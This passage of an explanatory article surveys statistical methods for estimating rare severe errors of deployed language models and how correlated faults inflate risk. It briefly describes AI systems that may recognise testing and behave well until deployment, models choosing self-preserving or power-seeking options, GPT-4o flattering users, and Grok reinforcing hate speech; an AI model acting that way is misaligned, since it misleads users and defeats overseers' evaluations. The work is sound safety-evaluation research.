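This plan also depends on human raters raising very few false alarms. If they wrongly called one in 1,000 acceptable answers catastrophic, the team would expect about two false alarms among the 1,800. Having two more raters check every catastrophic verdict would help guard against this and would take little work, since there are only 41.

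Human reviewers also miss flaws. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used language models to search records of AI agents' work for flaws in the tests themselves. When planning how many records to check, they assumed human reviewers would catch only 80% of the flaws. The models also found some flaws that the reviewers had trouble finding unaided.

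A team can also use a score for how likely each answer is to be wrong, rather than a yes-or-no flag. The team checks high-scoring answers more often and gives each one less weight in the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a version of this method that also divides the cases into groups. On a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong 1% of the time, 100 checks chosen this way did as well as about 900 random ones. The gains were much smaller on most of the paper's other datasets. With a poorly chosen score and no grouping, the method did slightly worse than random checking on a set of breast cancer cases.

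### Combining many judge scores with few human ones

Using a judge's measured accuracy to correct its counts in later tests assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers. In the example, the judge's estimated sensitivity is 40/51, or 78%, and its specificity is 99.2%. If the specificity were only 0.1 percentage points lower, the corrected count for the original test would fall from 2,550 per million to about 1,300. Measuring the specificity with a standard error of 0.1 points would take about 8,000 human-checked answers, more than the random check needs for the whole estimate.

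*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when such a correction saves human labels. The formula compares the number of labels needed to measure the judge's accuracy with the number needed for a random check of the same precision. When eight models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, the correction saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings. It saved none in any pairing on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images.

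The comparison is worse for the judge when errors are rare. By this formula, the judge in the example would need about five times as many human labels as checking a random sample would, even with unlimited judge scores. Choi and colleagues also leave out the checking needed to find enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge's accuracy. At 2,550 catastrophic errors per million, finding 50 would mean checking almost 20,000 randomly chosen answers.

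Lee and colleagues reach a similar result for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. The correction helps most when about half the answers are right. At the example's rate, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be above 99.7% for the correction to beat human checks alone.

Another approach is to have people rate a random sample of the answers the judge has scored. The estimate is the judge's average score on all the answers, plus the sample's average human score minus its average judge score. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. It doesn't require a stable judge, but the human sample has to represent the answers under test. In Fiedler's biology comparison, an improved version of the method with human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

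In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many human ratings a related method needs. If the judge's scores explain 70% of the variation in the human ratings, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores are as informative as 200 human ratings. In the example, the judge's flags explain only about 15% of the variation in the human verdicts, because four out of five flags are false. The judge can therefore reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most 15% if the team samples all answers at the same rate. Kim also allows unequal sampling, as long as the team knows each answer's chance of selection. The plan to check every flagged answer and one in 11 of the rest meets this condition.

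The table below gives the number of human checks each method needs to reach a typical error of 25% in the example. The figures for the third and fourth methods assume unlimited judge scores.

| Method | Human checks | Main assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 6,300 | none |
| Check all flagged answers and a random sample of the rest | 2,000 | none, but a poor judge saves less work |
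| Judge scores plus an evenly spread human sample | 5,300 | none, but a poor judge saves less work |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 33,000 | same accuracy on the new answers |

All four methods also assume that the human verdicts are right. A benchmark that compares 21 models would need a separate sample of human verdicts for each one, unless there was evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. At 2,000 checks per model, that is 42,000 checks, or 700 hours at one minute each.

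## Errors too rare to appear in a test

None of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,000 answers in Wang's table of expected counts scored 4.0. If the model invented a court case once in every 10,000 answers, a test of 4,000 answers would contain no invented cases 67% of the time, but a million queries would produce about 100.

### What a clean test rules out

A test without a single severe error can't reveal the true rate, but it does limit how high the rate could be. If each of N independent queries has probability p of a severe error, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ᴺ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

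(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 4,000 clean answers the limit is 3/4,000, or 750 per million.

| Clean queries | 95% upper limit, per million | Time for a law firm with 500 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 750 | 8 days |
| 30,000 | 100 | 2 months |
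| 300,000 | 10 | 1.6 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 16 years |

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below one per million, a deployer needs about three million queries without an error, or about 4.7 million if one error occurs. The model's true rate must be well below one per million for it to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per million would complete three million queries without an error only 22% of the time.

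The upper limit on the error rate is higher if the deployer wants more confidence. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on school mathematics problems, and some models made no errors in a million trials on some kinds of problem. Their paper, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reports an upper limit of 5.3 errors per million trials for those cases because it uses a two-sided 99% interval.

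A large company can easily collect three million queries, since ChatGPT receives that many in under two minutes. Grading the answers is harder, because people would need 50,000 hours at one minute per answer. An automated judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would leave them about 3,000 flagged answers to check, but if it caught only half of the severe errors, the upper limit on their rate would double from one to two per million.

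Measuring a rare error's rate takes even more queries than finding one example. Three million queries give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million error at least once, but measuring its rate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 million. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a paper on how often models reproduce their training data, likewise reports that a reliable estimate takes orders of magnitude more work than a single sighting.

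### The same limit for aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common target for flight-control software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one computer would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to demonstrate that rate. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such rates.

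They also rejected the popular shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of two separately written programs. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But nobody can confirm that the failures are independent without observing the very rare cases in which both programs fail. A deployer who adds a second model to catch the first one's errors and then multiplies their failure rates has the same problem.

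*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics, which combines a test result with what the tester believed beforehand. If the tester starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, t hours without failure give only an even chance of another t hours without failure. Likewise, a million queries without failure give only an even chance that the next million will also be free of failures, so anyone much more confident than that must have grounds other than the test.

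*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

### Forecasting from near misses

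A tester who only records whether each answer was bad ignores how close the model came to a bad answer. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a query that got a good answer today might get a bad one tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these near misses and used them to forecast what would happen with many more queries. Their method has five steps:

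1. For each test query, measure the *elicitation probability* p, the probability that a new answer to exactly that query shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to an *elicitation score*, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 10⁻⁶ gets a score of −2.63, 10⁻⁴ gets −2.22 and 0.5 gets 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of test queries that scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
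4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. To forecast for n queries, extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line.)

Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test queries is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. In a simplified forecast that draws a line through just these two points, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest expected probability by a third, from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 and so on.

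| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The model would almost certainly pass a test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once. But among a million similar queries, the riskiest one would get a bad answer about one time in 15.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the tail takes one of three forms, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form. Above a certain point, the share of queries that exceed a given score falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of score, as the number of earthquakes does with magnitude. However, the line describes how easily different queries produce one behaviour, not how severe the errors are.

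### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5. It measures how often users will hit on a query that reliably goes wrong.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of n queries gets a bad answer if each is asked once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

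The expected count is a different quantity, the sum of the elicitation probabilities, but it can be estimated from the same line. In the invented example, it is about 1.3 bad answers per million queries. Nearly two-thirds of that count comes from the riskiest one in 10,000 queries, and a test of 1,000 queries has only a 10% chance of including any of them. A deployer who averaged the elicitation probabilities in the test would therefore usually get a figure far below 1.3 per million.

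In their experiments, aggregate risk could be high even if no single query was especially dangerous.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues studied requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, up to 100,000 per substance. Collecting millions of answers to each request would have been impractical, so they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the exact probability of that answer, however small. This method doesn't count answers that give the same information in different words.

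Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses the average and spread of all the scores, so the many harmless queries largely determine its forecast for the worst ones.

| Forecast | Average error of the straight-line fit | Average error of the log-normal fit |
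|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50 and 2.4 a factor of about 250. If 72% of the forecasts behind the 1.7 average had an error below 1, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A deployer with a single forecast can't tell which group that forecast belongs to.

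Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line fit underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time.

The forecasts were closer when the behaviour was less rare. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers submitted each query 100 to 500 times and checked whether the answers contained useful instructions. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 instructions about its role, such as acting as a health assistant, and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06, but it rose to 0.19 when no role in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not.

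Jones and colleagues point out several weaknesses in the method. The line depends on only ten queries, so a different test set could give a different forecast, and even the ten highest scores may not be far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. The method gives no margin of error, and it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, which is false if attackers adapt their requests to the model. The largest deployments in the experiments had at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line a thousand times further than anyone has checked.

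### Importance sampling

Jones and colleagues need an elicitation probability for every test query, but asking a query 100 times can't measure probabilities much below 1%. *Importance sampling* lets researchers measure small probabilities with fewer samples. They sample from a different source in which the rare event is common, then weight each sample to correct for the change.

Angell and colleagues apply this to a model's answers. They create an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and use it to answer the same query k times. If p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) is the altered model's probability of writing it, the estimate is

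estimated probability = (1/k) × [ h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ) × p(xₖ)/q(xₖ) ]

where h(x) is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so half the time. The altered model is then 5,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer. If every harmful answer becomes more likely by that same factor, each one gets a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. The original model would usually give no harmful answer in 500 tries.

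Angell and colleagues showed that testing one answer per query can miss many harmful requests that a model will sometimes comply with. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests, and Qwen with 64%.

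Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. It also worked for estimating how often models invented facts or flattered users in response to harmless queries. The reduction in samples was largest for the rarest behaviours.

The smallest estimates are hard to check. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any query whose 10,000 answers contained nothing harmful. Yet some of their estimates are far below one in 10,000, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Confirming that figure would require more ordinary answers than anyone could afford to generate.

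Rewording changed this estimate even more than in the earlier Llama-3.1-8B example. The riskiest rewording had a probability of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times the original estimate. Shifts of several orders of magnitude were common, even though the rewordings weren't meant to get around the model's safeguards.

Angell and colleagues therefore also used extreme value theory to forecast the worst-query risk for new queries. They estimated the elicitation probabilities of 30% of the reworded queries and used them to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This test was fairly easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and, after a random split, nearly every original request probably had versions in both groups.

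### When the altered model fails differently

Importance sampling can go badly wrong if the altered model doesn't make the same kinds of mistake as the original. Suppose a model can destroy a company's records in two ways, by deleting them or by overwriting them, each with a probability of one in a million. The altered model deletes the records half the time but overwrites them no more often than the original. In 1,000 samples there will be about 500 deletions and almost certainly no overwriting. The estimate will be about one per million, when the true figure is two, and the samples will vary so little that the margin of error looks tiny.

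The formula is still correct on average, because about one set of samples in 1,000 would include a case of overwriting that has a weight of 1, which would raise the estimate to about 1,000 per million. But a deployer will normally take only one set of samples, and it will probably be one of the 999 that give an estimate that is too low.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to reduce this problem. The method adjusts the altered model step by step to make the failure more common, with a penalty for concentrating on a few ways of failing. The researchers tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. It was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events in the most easily verified group with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even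 when the comparison included training the altered model.

The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of the estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. That could be accurate enough for a deployer who only wants to know whether a failure happens once in a million answers or once in a billion. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample weights can't prove that the samples from the altered model cover every important way of failing. The events were also simple, such as a certain token appearing in the output, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

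### Sampling where failures concentrate

A tester can also ask an unaltered model more of the queries it tends to get wrong. Kim and colleagues did this with templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed only in names and numbers. The failures were very unevenly spread. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came from versions with the fraction 2/7. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, and the number 35 appeared in 81% of its failures.

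The procedure starts with random versions of a problem and records which names and numbers appear in the failures. It then makes those names and numbers more likely in the next round, and repeats this ten times. The final estimate weights each failure by the probability of drawing that version at random divided by its probability under the final selection. At least 10% of the final selection comes from random drawing, so no weight can exceed 10. A type of failure that the search overlooked can therefore widen the margin of error, but it can't cause the enormous jumps possible in the deleted-records example.

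For most combinations of model and template, the method needed between 1 and 20 times fewer queries than random testing. In the best case, which was an exception, it needed 156 times fewer, and for a few combinations it saved none. The savings were largest when the same inputs repeatedly caused failures, and smallest when the model failed often or unpredictably.

With these estimates, Kim and colleagues could distinguish models that looked equally good. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 254 times per million and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 614 times, though both were right more than 99.9% of the time. Each trial counted the majority verdict of 16 answers, so the rates for single answers would differ. A test of 4,000 random problems would have found about one failure for gpt-oss-20b and two or three for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

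But the search can improve only after it finds failures. If the early rounds produce none, it continues to sample queries at random, and the tester has to use the rule of three to bound the failure rate. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures. The tester also needs a description of all possible queries and their probabilities, which is simple for a template with a few blanks but not for whatever people might ask a chatbot.

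### Estimates from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to estimate the probability of errors too rare to appear in a test, without having to find an example. One of its motives is that an AI system might recognize when it is being tested and behave well until it is deployed. Tests could then find no failures, but the system's internal workings might still reveal the risk.

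ARC's essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simplified example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of a network to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No search could find such an input, but the probability can be estimated from the 20 separate rates alone. This estimate would be much too low if the features tended to occur together, and if they always did, the probability would be one in 100.

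Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's first choice when the input was random text of a certain kind. They used three very small language models. By running about 4.3 billion random inputs, they identified tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities.

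Wu and Hilton's main method of using the model's internals records the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the token being studied is the share of artificial records that would produce it. This works only if the two parts are independent, but Wu and Hilton could ensure only that they were uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

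The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling over inputs. Wu and Hilton still consider internal methods promising, because searching for an input that produces a rare output is sometimes hopeless. For example, a *hash function* scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a given output, but it is easy to estimate how often each output occurs.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined how these methods fail. Importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. The recombination method mostly overestimates rare events, because the two parts are not fully independent. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a deployer wouldn't have.

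Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event could consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. Chances that large are easy to measure. When overestimates and underestimates counted as equally bad, the method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three small models and about equal on the third. When underestimates counted as much worse, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate. A regulator who mainly fears missing a danger might therefore prefer recombination.

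ARC has since moved to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random parameters. Their algorithm starts from a mathematical description of the possible inputs and works out how the averages, the correlations and some more complicated patterns change from layer to layer, without ever running the network on an input.

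The algorithm estimated low probabilities much more accurately than ordinary sampling. For events with a probability of around two in a million, its typical error was under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. Sampling with that many runs would almost always have found no such events.

But a deployer needs estimates for trained networks, and the algorithm's guarantees hold only for random ones. Training creates patterns that the algorithm doesn't track. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work, ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest ARC has launched with at least $100,000 in prizes, which is also about random networks.

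### Assumptions about errors nobody has seen

All these methods assume that test queries are like real ones. They differ in what they assume about the part of the tail not observed in the test.

| Method | What the tester needs | Assumption about unseen errors | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | clean answers to independent queries | none | – |
| Straight-line forecast | elicitation probabilities for the riskiest test queries | the line stays straight | too high or too low |
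| Importance sampling over answers | the model's parameters | the altered model fails in the same ways as the original | usually too low |
| Sampling failure-prone queries | some observed failures and a list of possible queries | failures share features that the search can find | little or no saving |
| Estimates from internals | the model's parameters | internal features are independent or follow known patterns | too high or too low |

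The rule of three requires the weakest assumptions, but it gives only an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate. The other methods can produce much lower figures from the same number of queries because of their stronger assumptions, as Littlewood and Strigini's argument implies. A deployer who uses one of these lower figures should therefore be able to explain why the assumptions behind it hold for the model in question.

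A deployer's choice also depends on access to the model. A hospital that uses a proprietary assistant can't alter the model or inspect its internals. It can apply the rule of three, and it can estimate elicitation probabilities by asking each test query many times. Asking 1,000 queries 100 times each takes 100,000 answers, which is feasible, but the straight-line fit works only if at least ten of the queries sometimes go wrong.

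Only the straight-line forecast has an obvious way to improve during deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries as they arrive and updating the line. A deployer could forecast how risky the riskiest of the next 10,000 queries will be, compare the forecast with the measured result, and only then extend the line to 100,000.

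## What the assumption of independent queries does

The rule of three counts every error-free answer as separate evidence, which is right only if the queries are independent. Queries are independent if, once the underlying rates are known, an error on one doesn't change the probability of an error on another. Because of linearity of expectation, the expected count is the same with or without this assumption. But independence affects how much the actual count varies from one batch of a million queries to the next, including the chances of seeing no errors or very many. It also affects how wide a confidence interval from test data should be.

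### Two ways to average ten errors

Suppose two assistants each make an average of ten severe errors per million queries. Each query to the first has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a severe error. The second normally makes none, but in each million queries there is a 1-in-100 chance of a fault that causes 1,000 severe errors.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count per million | 10 | 10 |
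| Chance of no errors | 0.005% | 99% |
| Chance of 30 or more | 1 in 4 million | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the count | 3.2 | 99.5 |

A company that sent the second assistant 50 million queries would have a 61% chance of seeing no severe error, and might conclude that the true rate was close to zero. The company would need someone to deal with about ten errors per million queries from the first assistant, but for the second it would need a way to notice a fault quickly and switch the assistant off.

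Wang describes the benchmark's expected counts as applying "under i.i.d. deployment", meaning that queries are *independent and identically distributed*, which are two separate conditions. Queries are identically distributed if they all come from the same mix of requests and go to the same model. At Meyer's banquet, every guest has the same one-in-a-million chance of getting their own dish back, but the outcomes are completely dependent. Conversely, if a firm's staff always ask about case law in the morning and travel in the afternoon, the error rate differs between the two halves of the day, but the errors may still be independent.

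Wang's expected counts need neither condition, only the right average rate.

### A correlation of one in ten thousand

The *correlation* ρ between two queries is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. If every query has the same error probability p and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the count (the square of its standard deviation) is

variance = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

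The first part, np(1 − p), is the variance for independent queries. The second part comes from correlation between pairs of queries. Each query can be correlated with n − 1 others, so even a tiny correlation can have a large effect on the variance when n is a million.

Llama-3.1-8B has 9,750 expected catastrophic errors per million queries. The standard deviation of the actual count is about 98 if the queries are independent, but about 990 if the correlation between queries is 0.0001. The range that contains the count 95% of the time grows from 9,560–9,940 to roughly 7,800–11,700.

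Such a correlation would be too small to notice in pairs of queries. If one query ends in a catastrophic error, the chance that another does too rises only from 0.975% to 0.985%. But the correlation is equivalent to the catastrophic error rate drifting up or down by about 10% from one million queries to the next, which seems quite possible for a service that changes often.

This drift remains however much traffic there is. If the correlation stays at 0.0001 for every pair of queries, the standard deviation remains at about 10% of the expected count as queries are added. If the queries were independent, ten times as many would reduce it from 1% to 0.3%.

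The expected count and the variance together still don't determine the chance of no errors. Suppose a third assistant makes nine independent errors per million queries on average and also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fault that causes 10,000 more. Its expected count is 10 and its standard deviation is about 100, almost the same as for the assistant with the shared fault. But its chance of making no errors in a million queries is about 0.01%, compared with 99% for that assistant. A deployer who wants to know the chance of a month without errors therefore needs to know what kind of faults to expect, as well as how much the count varies.

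### Different questions and repeated questions

A mixture of safe and risky questions doesn't make the count vary more if each query is a fresh draw from the mixture. Assistant A's queries are an even mix of case law, with a catastrophic rate of 2.2%, and everyday questions, with a rate of 0.2%. Before its topic is known, each query has a 1.2% chance of a catastrophic error, whatever came before it. The count therefore has the same binomial distribution as if every query had a rate of 1.2%, with a standard deviation of 109 per million. If exactly half of every million queries were about case law, the standard deviation would be slightly lower, at 108.

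Counts are *overdispersed* if they vary more than they would if queries were independent. This happens when one random draw affects many queries. If a coin toss decided whether all of a million queries were about case law or everyday facts, the count would be close to either 22,000 or 2,000. The average would still be 12,000, but the standard deviation would be about 10,000.

Repeated questions have a similar effect. Wang generated the benchmark's answers at a *temperature* of 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token. In principle, everyone who asks the same question then gets the same answer. If a million queries consist of 10,000 questions asked 100 times each, each bad answer counts 100 times. The standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B would be ten times as large as with a million different questions, the same increase as from a correlation of 0.0001.

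A single popular question can roughly double the number of catastrophic errors. Suppose 10,000 of a million queries are the same question, perhaps because of something in the news, and the rest are all different. The model has about a 1% chance of getting that question catastrophically wrong, which would add 10,000 errors to the roughly 10,000 expected from the other queries.

At higher temperatures, the model can give a good answer to one user and a bad answer to the next, so copies of a question no longer all fail together. But they still share an elicitation probability, so copies of a risky question produce far more bad answers than copies of a safe one. The number of bad answers therefore varies less than at temperature 0 but more than it would with a thousand different questions.

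### Conversations and requests that spread

Queries in the same conversation are also likely to fail together, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input for the next one. If every conversation had 20 turns, and either every turn in a conversation contained a catastrophic error or none did, the standard deviation of the count would be about 4.5 times as large as with independent turns. Real conversations probably fall between these two cases.

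Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that affected whole sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Anthropic meant to delete the model's older reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. As a result, the model kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. A user who took a long break could have trouble for the rest of the session, but the bug didn't affect sessions without such a break.

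Errors can also spread between users. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, published antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update had brought back old instructions telling Grok to reflect the tone and context of the posts it was answering, so it tended to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. One bad post made further bad replies more likely. Public replies may also have prompted other users to try similar requests, although xAI didn't give a figure for this.

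In a simple model of such imitation, each failed request leads to an average of 0.9 further failed requests, with the number following a Poisson distribution. Failures then come in clusters of ten on average, and the standard deviation of the total number of failures is ten times as large as it would be for independent failures with the same expected count. If a test measured only the first failure in each cluster, its estimate of the expected count would also be ten times too low, because real traffic includes the copies.

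### Faulty updates and serving bugs

The strongest dependence between queries probably comes from the service. Millions of users share one model, one set of hidden instructions and the same servers, so a single change to any of these can affect every user on the same day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a change to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The company rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

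ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI hasn't published the share of answers that were sycophantic. If ChatGPT was still handling about a billion messages a day, as in December 2024, each additional percentage point of bad answers would have meant up to 10 million more a day.

OpenAI's tests before the launch, including a trial with a small number of users, had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company did not yet have a test specifically for sycophancy. More test questions of the same kind would have narrowed the confidence intervals without revealing the problem.

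Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives better measurements. On August 5, 2025, a bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

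Anthropic doesn't say how many of the misrouted requests got a severely wrong answer. Suppose the rate of severe errors was 1% on the right servers and 10% on the wrong ones. The expected count would then have been 10,720 per million queries at the initial misrouting rate and 24,400 at the peak. A deployer who assumed independent queries at the initial rate would have thought a count above about 11,000 very unlikely.

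The errors were unevenly spread across users too. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one misrouted message, a user's follow-ups usually went to the same wrong server. The misrouting rate also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

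Two more bugs overlapped with this one. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token. Whether this happened could depend on which operations the computer ran before or after, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. To a user, such failures would look random and unrelated, even though they had a common cause.

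The Claude Code problems of 2026 were similarly hard to recognize. Besides introducing the bug that deleted old reasoning, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on March 4 and told the model to write shorter answers on April 16. Each change affected different users at different times. Tests before release showed no decline from the instruction to be brief, but a broader set of tests later showed that it had lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation.

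Some faults last only hours. The Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot's replies. In August 2026, a technical glitch caused Grok to give nonsensical answers, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). xAI said its services remained operational, so a deployer who monitored only whether the chatbot was online could have missed the glitch.

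A harmless case shows how strongly a shared cause can concentrate an odd behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. This is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT, so a user who had chosen this personality would have seen them repeatedly.

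### Several models with the same mistake

A deployer might try to limit shared faults by using models from several companies. This helps against a bug in one company's servers, but different models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 42% across 349 models in one collection of test results and 60% across 71 models in another. Both rates were about double the researchers' baselines or more. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so replacing weak models with better ones may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing models' answers.

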